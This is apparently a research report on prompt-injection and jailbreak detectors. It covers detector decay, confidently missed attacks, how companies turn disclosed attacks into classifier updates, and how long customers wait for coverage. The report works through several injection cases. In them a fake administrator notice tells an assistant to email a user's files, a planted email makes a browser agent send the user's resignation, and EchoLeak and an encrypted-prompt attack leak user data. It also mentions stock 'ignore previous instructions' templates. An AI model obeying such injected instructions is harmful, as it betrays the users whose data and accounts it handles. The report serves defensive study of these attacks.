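Retraining a detector on inputs labelled by the current version can work if attacks change gradually. Suppose people reword a jailbreak a little each week. The current detector still flags most copies of this week's version, so the next detector learns from them and is more likely to catch the following version. If attackers instead switch to an attack the current detector misses, it labels those inputs as harmless, and retraining on them trains the next detector to let them through.

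Self-training made the detector worse when Piet and colleagues started with only one week of correctly labelled data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 98.0% of jailbreaks without retraining, 97.5% with weekly self-training, and 96.3% with self-training every two months. Retraining on correct labels still reached 99.7% or more. To save computation, the researchers also tried retraining on only the half of the data the detector was least certain about. Even with a full month of labels at the start, this lowered the detection rate from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below that of the detector they never retrained.

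The self-trained detector did worse when attacks changed abruptly. Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of software-generated jailbreak that were absent from their dataset. Among the prompts that got a harmful answer from the main model, the detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second check called active monitoring. When the main model gives a harmful answer, another model separates the jailbreak from the request. The system then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and counts how many types of harm appear in the answers. This check caught 51% of one unfamiliar kind of jailbreak and 79% of the other. It was less accurate than the self-trained detector on the main dataset, so the researchers suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts.

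### Does the same happen with prompt injection?

Injection detectors face the same pressures, but the numbers from *JailbreaksOverTime* may not apply to them. The 3,000 simulated examples came from only 76 jailbreaks, so each jailbreak appeared about 40 times on average. The same jailbreak had often appeared in an earlier week's data, which makes retraining easier than it would be against attacks written for a single target.

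The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. In the simulation, a jailbreak's popularity depends on chatbot users' votes, not on whether the detector misses it. The study therefore leaves out selection for jailbreaks that evade the detector, which is what makes attacks different from ordinary distribution shift. Attackers who did adapt could make the detector get worse faster.

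Labels are also a difficulty because, for direct injection, the correct label for a prompt can depend on what the application's developer has forbidden. Piet and colleagues assume that the label never changes. Active monitoring has a similar problem because it starts from a harmful answer. An injected instruction to forward an email may produce nothing that a filter for harmful text would flag.

No published study appears to have compared fixed and retrained injection detectors on attacks in date order, partly because of a lack of data. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that most security benchmarks have no usable dates, and that a single snapshot cannot show change over time however researchers divide it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) and *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) update detectors through successive new threats, but those threats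 are jailbreaks or harmful requests. *COPA* (2026) uses a sequence of injection variants, but it trains the main model to resist them, not a detector.

*BrowseSafe++*, released in October 2026, contains 32,187 dated injections that a deployed browser agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. Its main experiments compare models, page formats and tasks, but another team could measure decay by training a detector on the early months and testing it on the later ones. That test might still underestimate decay, because Chen and colleagues found their candidate pages with an existing classifier and 25 text patterns, and the data would not include a new family of injections that both missed.

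### Confident misses

Biswas (2026) found in *Confidently Wrong* that the attacks a detector misses often score far from its threshold. Developers therefore can't rely on a rise in borderline inputs to show that the detector needs retraining against new attacks.

Biswas tested four detectors on prompt injections and jailbreaks. Three were released classifiers: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million-parameter and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The fourth was Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model used as a judge. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in the deepset collection of direct injections, then kept that threshold for all the other data. The shifts are therefore between datasets, not over time.

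| Measure | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, direct injections | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Missed, scams and misinformation injected into documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Missed, instructions in documents that change the model's task | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| Missed, jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
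| Flagged, harmless documents | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Flagged, harmless prompts with trigger words | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

All four detectors did well on jailbreaks and badly on documents with instructions that changed the task, such as requests for a translation or an encoded answer. These instructions were overrides without harmful content. In a follow-up experiment, the three classifiers gave such instructions inside documents average scores of 0.07 or less. Biswas concludes that the classifiers respond more to suspicious or harmful wording than to the presence of an inserted instruction. A detector like that can become much less useful when an application moves from typed messages to documents.

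Biswas measured confidence with a quantity called severity:

S = average of (1 − p) over the missed attacks

where p is the detector's score. A severity near 1 means that the missed attacks scored close to zero. Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97% across the classifiers, while severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. The judge's severity was 1.00 on every set of attacks.

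Part of this result follows from the thresholds. Prompt Guard 2 86M had a threshold of only 0.004, so any attack it missed had to score below 0.004 and have a severity above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that missed attacks scored, on average, two to thirty times lower than the threshold. A thirtyfold gap is convincing, but an attack that scores half of 0.004 is still fairly close to the threshold. *DriftNet* (2026) offers some independent support. Its detector, which examines an agent's whole sequence of actions for injection, also made its errors with high confidence, not near the threshold.

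If a company sends only uncertain inputs to human reviewers, the reviewers will rarely see attacks like these. Retraining on uncertain inputs has the same weakness. Piet and colleagues found that their fixed detector's confidence on jailbreaks declined slowly over the months. A developer would find this decline hard to use as a warning, because they tracked the lowest-scoring jailbreak each day, and finding it requires knowing which prompts are jailbreaks.

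False alarms aren't a reliable sign that a detector is failing either. A company using ProtectAI-v2 would soon notice that it was flagging 40% of harmless documents. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged under 3% of them, so users would have had little reason to complain, even though it missed at least nine in ten of the attacks hidden in documents.

Calibration error, a standard check on scores, can also be low despite this problem. It measures how far a detector's scores are from the actual frequency of attacks. In a well-calibrated detector, about 20% of the inputs that score 0.2 are attacks. On the documents containing scams and misinformation, Prompt Guard 2 86M had a calibration error of only 0.06, even though its average score for the attacks was about 0.09. Only 60 of the 838 inputs (7%) were attacks, so even scoring them all at zero would have added at most about 0.07 to the error.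 Attacks are usually much rarer in real traffic, where they would affect the error even less.

Labelled examples from the new source can show whether a detector needs a new threshold or different training. On the task-changing instructions, the judge had an AUC of 0.91, so it usually ranked attacks above harmless documents, and a lower threshold might recover some of the missed attacks. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUC of 0.42, which is worse than chance. When Biswas reset its threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents, it missed 99% of the attacks. A detector like this needs different training, because no threshold can separate inputs that it ranks in the wrong order.

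Many of the attacks that the detectors missed would have succeeded. Biswas ran the document injections on two small Qwen models with no other defence, and 41% succeeded on one and 43% on the other. The missed attacks succeeded about as often as those the detectors caught.

These tests used fixed attacks. Biswas also tried an automated attacker on 91 of the injections, and the miss rate of Prompt Guard 2 86M rose from 59% to 99%. However, the altered injections worked less well on the model behind the detector, and only 15% of them both passed the detector and succeeded.

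### Old attacks stay in use

New attacks don't necessarily replace old ones. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed prompt injections, found by searching 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 web crawl, along with two other sources. Many repeated the same text with small changes, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Each of the ten most widespread templates contains a command to ignore or disregard earlier instructions, an attack already familiar in 2022.

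The injections also tended to last. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. The sample included only pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so we can't tell from it how many others had appeared and been removed before then. When they revisited the pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements had disappeared.

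The search was biased toward old attacks because it looked for 3,963 known phrases and their variations. *BrowseSafe++* relied less on fixed phrases. Only about 11% of its attacks (4,180) are of the "ignore previous" type, but that type still ranks fourth among the 24 in the collection.

Common attacks aren't always dangerous. Many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were attempts by website owners to stop AI systems from copying their content. The 13 models tested followed the injected instruction in less than 2% of 5,200 runs. An old detector may therefore block a large share of attacks but prevent a smaller share of the harm.

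Even so, a detector can remain useful for a long time. In the last month of *JailbreaksOverTime*, the detector that Piet and colleagues had trained only on the first month still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

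## How is a disclosed attack turned into a classifier update?

Suppose a researcher reports that a shared document can hijack an office assistant. The document contains hidden text, written as a notice from the company's IT administrator, with instructions to drop the user's request and email the user's files to an outsider. This attack is an indirect injection from the claimed authority family. Updating a classifier to catch it requires people to reproduce the attack, write variants of it, retrain the classifier and release the new version in stages.

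*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google turns disclosed attacks into classifier updates for Gmail, Docs and its other office applications. The classifiers scan the emails and files that Google's Gemini model is about to read. The system removes any that contain malicious instructions, and blocks the response if all of them do (Google, *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*, 2025).

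### From report to catalogue entry

Google collects attacks from four sources. Its security staff attack the products by hand, and software generates and revises other attacks. Outside researchers report attacks through a reward programme, which includes live events where invited researchers try unreleased features. Google also monitors social media, blogs and the press for publicly disclosed attacks.

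A company that watches public sources gets more reports than its analysts can read. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, describe how Cisco deals with this for both prompt injections and jailbreaks. Every night, software collects new research papers and security reports and gives each one a priority from 0 to 5:

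P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the priority of the attack technique, M the priority of the affected models, and S the credibility of the source. E rates how easy the attack is to use and to turn into a rule or training data. Suppose the fake notice has T = 5, M = 4 and E = 4. Its priority is 4.67 if the source is highly credible (S = 5), but 3.67 if S = 2. With a cut-off of 4, an analyst would see the first report and the software would archive the second, although the attack is the same. Cisco gives preprints a lower credibility score because nobody has reviewed them, so a real attack described in a preprint could wait in the archive.

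Google's security teams enter each new attack in a central catalogue. They reproduce it, check for duplicates, categorize it by technique and impact, and pass it to the team responsible.

Prompt injections are harder to reproduce than ordinary software bugs because a model can respond differently each time. An attack that works 30% of the time has about a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, and a hurried analyst might then close the report. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts a third-party prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. This keeps out flukes, but it would also exclude the 30% attack, which could still hijack about 300 assistants if 1,000 of them read a document containing it.

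A reproduced attack doesn't always call for retraining, because the detector may already catch it. *Closing the Loop* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a weekly process at the software company StackOne that gives the attack to several leading models to see whether any follows it, and runs StackOne's detector on the same text. Attacks that fool a model and get past the detector become priority training examples. The detector missed 7 of 104 samples in one June 2026 run and 31 of 54 new samples in the next. Dingeto warns that these figures aren't detection rates, since the process looks for hard cases, and its sources include jailbreaks as well as injections. Ignoring attacks that the leading models resist saves effort, but a customer may be using a weaker model.

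Removing duplicates means deciding how similar two attacks must be to count as one. StackOne compares the embedding of each new technique with the embeddings of techniques it already has. If the cut-off is too loose, the software discards new attacks that merely resemble old ones. If it is too strict, near-copies fill the training data, and the classifier gives most weight to the attacks people reported most often.

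The choice of family affects which variants come next. If an analyst assigns the fake notice to the hidden-text family, the variants may hide their text in many ways but always use the same pretext. A classifier trained on them could miss a visible message from a fake administrator.

### Why a point fix can ship first

Google can block some attacks before it retrains a model. A central policy engine controls several of its defences, and Gavish explains that staff can change the engine's settings faster than they can retrain a model. For the fake notice, they might block text that matches a pattern, which would stop only close copies. They might instead stop the assistant from sending an email straight after reading a shared document. This would work against reworded versions too, but it would also block users who wanted the assistant to do that.

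Cisco's quick fixes are signatures, text patterns written for YARA, a tool analysts normally use to classify malware. A YARA rule can combine several patterns with conditions such as "and" and "or". Swanda and colleagues find that signatures suit attacks built on a template.

A signature needs no training data, and its effects are easier to predict than those of retraining. If a system flags whatever either the classifier or a signature catches, a new signature, like a new entry in a store of known attacks, can only add flags, and only to matching texts that the classifier had passed. A collection of a million old prompts might contain 40 such texts, few enough for an analyst to read. Retraining can change the score of every prompt in the collection. Cisco also stores the classifier's scores, so it can test how a new signature affects the whole system without running the classifier again.

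At Cisco, a signature protects customers while the company retrains its classifier, and the signature's matches help to label new data. Before release, analysts test the retrained classifier and write more signatures to correct its systematic errors, including false alarms. Swanda and colleagues report no detection rates for the system, so it is unknown how much protection the signatures give during retraining.

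### Labels

Each training example needs a label, and mistakes among the examples labelled harmless are especially serious. Suppose a company won't release a detector that flags more than 0.1% of harmless texts. It tests the detector on 10,000 texts labelled harmless, but 50 of them are really attacks. A perfect detector would flag all 50 and fail the test with a measured false-positive rate of 0.5%. Swanda and colleagues therefore argue that the share of harmless labels that are wrong has to be lower than the false-positive rate the company wants.

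Cisco combines labels from several language models, human reviewers, signatures and the original sources. A classifier trained on labels from only one tool would learn to repeat that tool's mistakes. People can't review everything, so Cisco's software selects samples for them, such as detections in customer traffic and near-misses. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it is unlikely to find the confident misses that Biswas measured.

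### Writing variants with Simula

A report of a new attack supplies only one or a few examples. Google generates more with Simula, a system that uses language models to write synthetic data, meaning examples that aren't collected from real use. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) explains how Simula works. Google hasn't published the categories it uses for prompt injection, so the categories below are invented.

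1. A model lists the ways in which examples can differ. For the fake notice, these might be who the attacker claims to be, what the attacker wants and what kind of document carries the text.
2. It expands each of these into a tree of categories. "Claims to be staff" might divide into IT, payroll and management, and each of those into particular jobs.
3. It picks a combination, such as a payroll manager, a forwarded attachment and a set of meeting notes, and turns this into an instruction for writing one example. It can make some of these instructions more complex.
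4. A model writes the example, and a critic (another call to a model) checks that it meets the requirements. Simula revises or rejects examples that don't.

Five pretexts, four goals and ten kinds of document give 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 combinations. A set of 100 examples can cover at most half of them, and a set of 800 can include four examples of each.

The tree may be missing a category. Davidson and colleagues compared Simula's trees with six made by experts. Simula's covered roughly three quarters of the experts' categories, while a model that wrote its tree without the critic covered about half. If nobody thinks of a pretext, the data will contain no examples of it, and counting the covered categories won't reveal the gap.

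Examples also tend to become more alike as a model writes more of them for one combination. Simula counters this by having the model write several instructions at once and keeping only some, or by showing the model its earlier attempts.

The critic can also remove the wrong examples. In a test on maths problems, it tended to reject answers to problems that the model rated as harder. A critic with the same tendency might discard the subtlest attacks. In the main experiments, the critic rejected between 2% and 61% of the examples. The rate was highest in law, where the model that wrote the questions was weak. A variant that matches its description may also fail to hijack an assistant, so checking whether it works takes a separate test like StackOne's.

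Davidson and colleagues trained a small model on Simula's data and tested it on cyber threats, law, maths and general knowledge. The full system nearly always did best. Harder examples improved accuracy by 10% in maths, but only easier ones helped in law. None of the tests involved prompt injection. *Designing synthetic datasets for the real world* (Davidson and Harkous, 2026) reports that Simula is the main source of synthetic data for Gemini's safety classifiers, but this doesn't show how well those classifiers work.

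Gavish reports that the new workflow "boosted synthetic data generation by 75%", but doesn't specify whether this refers to volume or speed. The figure measures data production, not how many attacks Google's classifiers catch, and Gavish gives no detection rates. If Google used to write 1,000 variants of an attack and now writes 1,750, the extra 750 may improve the classifier a lot or, if they are near-copies, hardly at all. It would take experiments to show whether synthetic variants help a classifier catch real attacks.

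### Harmless text that resembles the attack

A classifier trained on hundreds of fake notices may learn that any message from an administrator is an attack. The training data therefore also need real notices, including some that ask staff to forward a file. StackOne collects harmless texts that its detector wrongly flags and adds them to the training data as hard negatives (harmless examples that are easy to mistake for attacks). Kale and Vishwanath's retrained probe raised far fewer false alarms after they added hard negatives. Gavish describes how Google generates attacks but not how it chooses harmless examples.

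The best harmless examples come from real customers, but their emails and documents are private. Cisco stores customers' prompts only when they allow it.

Public data bring a different risk because anyone can publish a dataset. Dingeto considers an attacker who plants examples in public data to create a blind spot or cause false alarms. StackOne gives low priority to supposed attacks that work on none of its test models, and it tests the detector on harmless data before release. Neither safeguard fully covers a real attack that the process mislabels as harmless. The detector would flag the attack, the process would add it as a hard negative, and retraining would train the detector to let similar attacks through.

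### Retraining and testing

Google retrains its classifiers on the new data. For defences that use a language model as a judge, its staff revise the model's instructions and measure the results.

To test a retrained classifier, Google divides the synthetic data into a training set and a validation set. The classifier never trains on the validation examples, but they may closely resemble examples it did train on. Suppose Simula writes 200 variants of the fake notice, and Google randomly puts 160 in the training set and 40 in the validation set. Detecting 95% of those 40 would show that the classifier recognises new variants of this notice, but not that it would recognise the next attack someone reports. Holding out every variant of some attacks would be a harder test. Gavish doesn't specify which kind of split Google uses.

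Automatic checks for overlap can miss paraphrased attacks. Davidson and colleagues removed generated questions that shared most of their 13-word sequences with a question in the test set, but a paraphrased attack may share no such sequence with the original.

Google also tests whole products by simulating attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs, using a standard set of test material, once with a new defence switched on and once with it off. The difference shows how much the defence adds to the product's other protections, including Gemini's own resistance, but not the defence's detection rate. For example, if 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed without a new classifier and 40 succeed with it, the classifier must have flagged at least the 60 attacks it stopped. It may also have flagged any number of the 900 that would have failed anyway, so its detection rate could be anywhere from 6% to 96%.

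A point fix can distort this comparison. If a pattern already blocks the original notice, the new classifier will appear to add no protection against that notice. Testers would have to turn off the pattern in both runs to see whether the classifier could replace the pattern.

### Release gates

SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the abstract of a talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, describes retraining a classifier of harmful prompts and jailbreaks on attacks it missed and legitimate prompts it wrongly blocked. Customers receive the new version only if it passes a release gate, which requires that its detection rate does not fall and its false positives stay within a set limit.

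The table applies such a gate to three invented candidates. The detection rate on old attacks must not fall, and the false-positive rate must not exceed 0.5%.

| Version | Old attacks caught | Variants of the new attack caught | Harmless texts flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 92% | 10% | 0.4% | In use |
| Candidate A | 93% | 88% | 1.1% | Rejected, too many false alarms |
| Candidate B | 84% | 90% | 0.4% | Rejected, misses more old attacks |
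| Candidate C | 92% | 71% | 0.5% | Released |

The gate selects the candidate that is worst at catching the new attack. This is a reasonable choice for most customers, but a classifier that has been retrained on the attack can still miss 29% of the attack's variants.

A release gate can also pass a bad detector by chance if the test set is small. With 1,000 harmless texts, a false-positive limit of 0.5% allows five false alarms. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 1%, twice the limit, would still pass about 7% of the time. A team that retrains every week and releases every version that passes will eventually release one that exceeds the limit.

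StackOne's gate requires the false-positive rate to hold on a fixed set of harmless data, however many new attacks the retrained detector catches. Most of StackOne's process can run without supervision, but a person decides whether to retrain and whether to propose the new version for release.

After its offline tests, Cisco also runs the new version in shadow mode, where it scores live inputs alongside the current version but has no effect on customers. These inputs have no labels, so staff look at what share of them the new version flags. If the share rises from 0.5% to 0.9%, the detector may be catching more attacks or raising more false alarms, and someone has to read a sample to find out which. Cisco then moves customers over gradually, so some wait longer for protection, and keeps the old version available in case it has to go back. The whole sequence takes days to weeks.

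### Protect AI's second version

An early example of an update with published figures for both versions is the free prompt injection classifier from the security company Protect AI. The company released the first version in November 2023 and the second in 2024. In *NEW to LLM Guard*, it credits its users with pointing out many of the first version's faults. Protect AI collected more than 300,000 prompts and generated synthetic examples aimed at those faults.

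Users had asked for better jailbreak detection, but Protect AI removed most jailbreaks from the new version's training data because it thought jailbreaks needed a separate classifier. A customer who had used the first version to catch some jailbreaks could therefore lose protection by upgrading.

The figures below come from Laiyer.ai's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection*, which covers the first version, and Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that were attacks.

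| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the version's own evaluation set | 99.99% | 99.93% |
| Accuracy on 20,000 prompts from other datasets | 94.8% | 95.25% |
| Detection rate on those prompts | 99.6% | 99.74% |
| Precision on those prompts | 90.9% | 91.59% |

Both versions look almost perfect on their own evaluation sets. On the 20,000 outside prompts, version 1 made about 1,040 mistakes and version 2 about 950, a difference of about 90 that Protect AI called "substantially improved". The published figures imply that about half of the prompts were attacks and that the false-positive rate fell only from about 10% to about 9%. Version 2 would have passed a gate that required no loss on either measure, but would have failed any gate with a strict limit on false positives.

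Protect AI pointed out that classifiers of this size are cheap enough to train that it could update them as often as every week.

### Looking for attacks before outsiders find them

The update process can start with a report, but companies also use software to search for attacks themselves, so that they can prepare a defence before anyone outside discloses or uses them.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a search of this kind for Atlas, a browser in which an agent can read pages and act for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success, to train a language model to write prompt injections. This attacker model proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the browser agent would respond. The attacker receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the injection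 and tries again several times before settling on a final version. Outsiders never see this reasoning, and OpenAI hopes the extra information will keep its attacker ahead of outside attackers.

The attacker found one attack that used a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI reports that the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. It doesn't say how many there were or show that outsiders would have found them. The search is also limited by how realistic its simulator is.

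Bolloju's team attacks its own classifier in a similar way, using agents that keep writing new jailbreaks. The agents found jailbreaks that the classifier confidently missed and prompts that it wrongly blocked, errors that didn't show up in the usual test scores. They also produced so many findings that sorting out the false ones became a problem.

OpenAI's main response was to retrain the browser agent, which is different from updating a detector. A detector would be trained on the malicious email with the label "attack", while the agent is trained on the whole task, where the correct behaviour is to write the out-of-office reply and ignore the email. A retrained agent may resist an attack without anyone noticing it, whereas a detector can raise an alert. A detector can also protect several models at once, while retraining the agent changes a model that is used for many other tasks. Gavish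 likewise treats training Gemini to resist injections as separate from the work on Google's classifiers.

OpenAI released the retrained agent to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it, but doesn't say whether those safeguards included a retrained detector. It also doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the update.

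## How long does it take for a disclosed attack to be covered?

Coverage lag, which runs from disclosure until a given customer has coverage, is the sum of four waits:

L = C + T + R + A

The developer takes time C to confirm the report, T to train an update, and R to test and release it. A is the time until the customer is running the update. Suppose a researcher privately reports the fake administrator's notice on 1 March (the dates in this example are invented).

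| Step | Date | Days taken | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer confirms the attack | 6 March | 5 | 5 |
| Developer finishes training the update | 20 March | 14 | 19 |
| Developer releases the update | 3 April | 14 | 33 |
| Customer's application switches to it | 3 July | 91 | 124 |

This customer would be protected one week sooner if the developer trained the update twice as fast, and 13 weeks sooner if the customer adopted the update on the day of its release. A point fix can give some protection in the meantime.

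The last wait depends on how customers get the detector. It can be zero when the developer runs one version for everyone, and months when customers can choose between versions. Customers who download a detector and run it themselves may never switch. The sum of the waits is the full time to coverage only if the new version catches enough of the attack's variants. A customer who wants 90% of them caught is still waiting if the update catches 71%.

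### Private disclosure and the visible lag

Outsiders usually hear of an attack only when the researcher publishes it. If that happens p days after the private report, the lag they can see is

V = L − p

Suppose the researcher in the example publishes on 10 April, 40 days after the report. A customer who switched on the day of release had a lag of 33 days, so V is −7 days and the customer was protected a week before publication. For the customer who switched on 3 July, V is 84 days.

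EchoLeak had a negative visible lag because Microsoft fixed it before it was made public. It was an indirect injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office applications, in which one email could make the assistant leak a company's internal data. The security company Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and both published on 11 June (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The lag is between −41 and −11 days counted from publication, depending on the day in May, and three to five months counted from the private report. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

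These dates are for a product fix, not a classifier update. Copilot already had a classifier for indirect injections, and the email got past it. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that limit what Copilot does with material from outside the company, but they don't mention retraining the classifier. A product fix can prevent data theft even if the classifier still scores the email as harmless. We therefore know roughly how long Microsoft took to fix the product, but not when its classifier began to detect the attack, or whether it ever did.

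Developers of ordinary software normally fix a vulnerability before it is published. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that had a patch on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers had written the fix before publication in 97.1% of cases, with a median gap of 18 days. The sample leaves out vulnerabilities without a public patch, so it overstates how often a fix comes first. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites a study of 312 vulnerabilities in Java software, where the fix came first about 86% of the time.

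Published cases of prompt injection are a biased sample. Researchers tend to publish when a company has fixed the flaw or stopped answering them, so cases where the company is still working on a fix are mostly missing.

### Waiting for confirmation

On 3 June 2026, researchers at the security company Adversa AI reported an attack on xAI's assistant, Grok. The attack, an indirect injection from the encoded-instruction family, made Grok leak a user's chats and other personal information. According to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, the researchers contacted xAI again on 4 and 10 August and got no response. The attack still worked on 20 August, 78 days after the report, when the news site Ars Technica published *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026). SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting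 malicious prompts* (2026) gives the same outcome, but it summarizes the Ars Technica article and isn't a separate check. xAI may have been working on a fix without telling anyone, so we can't tell from its silence which of the four waits was the longest.

The researchers also used the technique as a jailbreak against Google's Gemini. They couldn't report this to Google's vulnerability disclosure programme, which excludes jailbreaks. Rules like this can prevent the first wait from starting. *"Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features"* (2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, found that the policies began to cover AI flaws only after researchers had described them and real incidents had occurred. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection than for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it.

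Even a cooperative company can take months to address a disclosed flaw. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim Security co-founder Adir Gruss said Microsoft took five months to address EchoLeak, which he considered very slow. He said the flaw was so new that it took time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found further problems in May.

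Novelty is probably not the whole explanation. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier injection flaw in the same assistant, which also exposed data from a user's inbox but required the user to click a link. Microsoft received that report in February 2024 and fixed the flaw in July, about as long as it later took to fix EchoLeak. OpenAI was faster with ShadowLeak, an indirect injection against the research agent in ChatGPT. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) dates the report to June 2025 and the fix to early August, with an acknowledgement in September. These dates don't show how much of the time went to confirming each flaw and how much to fixing it, and they cover products rather than detectors.

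### Twenty-one months of changes to Model Armor

Model Armor is a service Google Cloud sells for screening prompts and responses in other companies' applications. One of its filters looks for both prompt injections and jailbreaks, and Google publishes the dates of changes to that filter. The table lists every announced change to what the filter detects or to where an improved version is available. Most entries come from Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, but the November entry and the reason for the version 4 changes come from its *Model Armor filter version history*.

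| Date | Change to the filter | Where it applied | Days since previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2025 | First release note for the service | No region named | n/a |
| 21 March 2025 | Higher efficacy | No region named | 46 |
| 19 June 2025 | More threats flagged | One US region | 90 |
| 23 September 2025 | Upgraded model, better at four kinds of attack | EU | 96 |
| 30 January 2026 | Better accuracy, fewer false positives | Mumbai and Singapore | 129 |
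| 31 March 2026 | Fewer false positives and misses | No region named | 60 |
| 25 May 2026 | Version 3, with a new model | Customers on "Latest" | 55 |
| 16 June 2026 | Version 3 made available | Mumbai and Toronto, on "Latest" | 22 |
| 22 June 2026 | Version 3 made available, with better accuracy | Singapore, on "Latest" | 6 |
| 18 September 2026 | Version 4, with minor changes to reduce false positives | Customers on "Latest" | 88 |
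| 9 October 2026 | Better accuracy on emails, documents and files from Google Workspace | US and EU, version 3 or later | 21 |
| 12 November 2026 | Version 4 updated to catch more indirect injections, attacks in tool calls, and jailbreaks | Version 4 | 34 |

Google also raised the amount of text the filter can read, to 2,000 tokens in May 2025, 10,000 that July and 65,536 in August 2026. It announced in June 2025 that it had tested the filter in nine languages, and in September 2026 it began a preview of rules that let customers exempt certain words and phrases. Such changes can affect which attacks the filter catches, even if Google doesn't retrain it.

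The eleven changes came 59 days apart on average. An attack disclosed on a random day in this period would have waited longer than half of that, because more days fall in the long gaps than in the short ones. If dᵢ is the length of each gap, the average wait until the next change is

W = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / 2(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) = 52,559 / (2 × 647) ≈ 41 days

A single customer could wait much longer, because about half of the changes applied only in certain regions. In most US regions, Google announced no improvement in the filter's detection between 21 March 2025 and 31 March 2026, a gap of 375 days.

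The 41 days don't measure how long Google takes to cover a disclosed attack, because none of these entries names one, and most don't even name a family of attacks. The September 2025 entry comes closest, listing a well-known persona jailbreak, manipulation of system instructions, unauthorised actions and attempts to retrieve sensitive information. Suppose someone disclosed a new fake-conversation attack on 1 April 2026. Version 3 appeared 54 days later, but the old filter might already have caught the attack, and version 3 might still miss it. Some changes may have had little to do with new attacks, since Google mentioned false positives in its notes on all eight of the 2026 changes.

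### When customers get the new version

A Model Armor customer can choose a numbered filter version or one of two labels, "Stable" (the default) and "Latest", which Google moves from version to version. According to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*, Google promotes a version to "Stable" once it has passed rigorous testing, customers use it consistently every day, and few of them have problems with it. Customers on "Latest" therefore get new protection first and find many of the faults.

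Version 3 appeared under "Latest" on 25 May 2026. On 3 August, Google announced that this version would become "Stable" on 31 August. Google missed that date and announced on 2 September that the switch would happen by 25 September. It made the switch in most regions on 18 September, 116 days after the first release. Google gave no reason for the delay.

| Customer's setting | Date version 3 took effect | Days after 25 May |
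|---|---|---|
| "Latest", most regions | 25 May | 0 |
| "Latest", Singapore | 22 June | 28 |
| "Stable", most regions | 18 September | 116 |
| "Stable", Melbourne | 25 September | 123 |
| Version 1 or 2, never changed by the customer | 17 December (planned) | 206 |

The last row follows from Google's rules for old versions. A version stays available for 90 days after it loses the "Stable" label, and then Google screens the customer's traffic with the current "Stable" version. In Seoul, version 1 remained "Stable" after September, with no date for a replacement.

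Google can promote a version early to protect customers against a critical threat, so in an emergency they might wait less than 116 days. A cautious customer has good reason to wait, since a new version can block text that the old one let through. Google recommends a fixed version number to customers who want unchanging behaviour, but this may not keep the filter unchanged, since the November update altered version 4 without giving it a new number.

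How much a delay matters depends on how quickly an attacker can use it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which concerns jailbreaks, describes a hypothetical developer that trains its safeguards against newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, so an attacker gets only a few answers before a jailbreak stops working. An attacker who obtained five harmful answers a day would get about five under that schedule, but 580 if the jailbreak kept working for 116 days. The daily schedule is an assumption in a worked example, and no developer is known to have achieved it.

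### Prompt Guard, a detector customers install themselves

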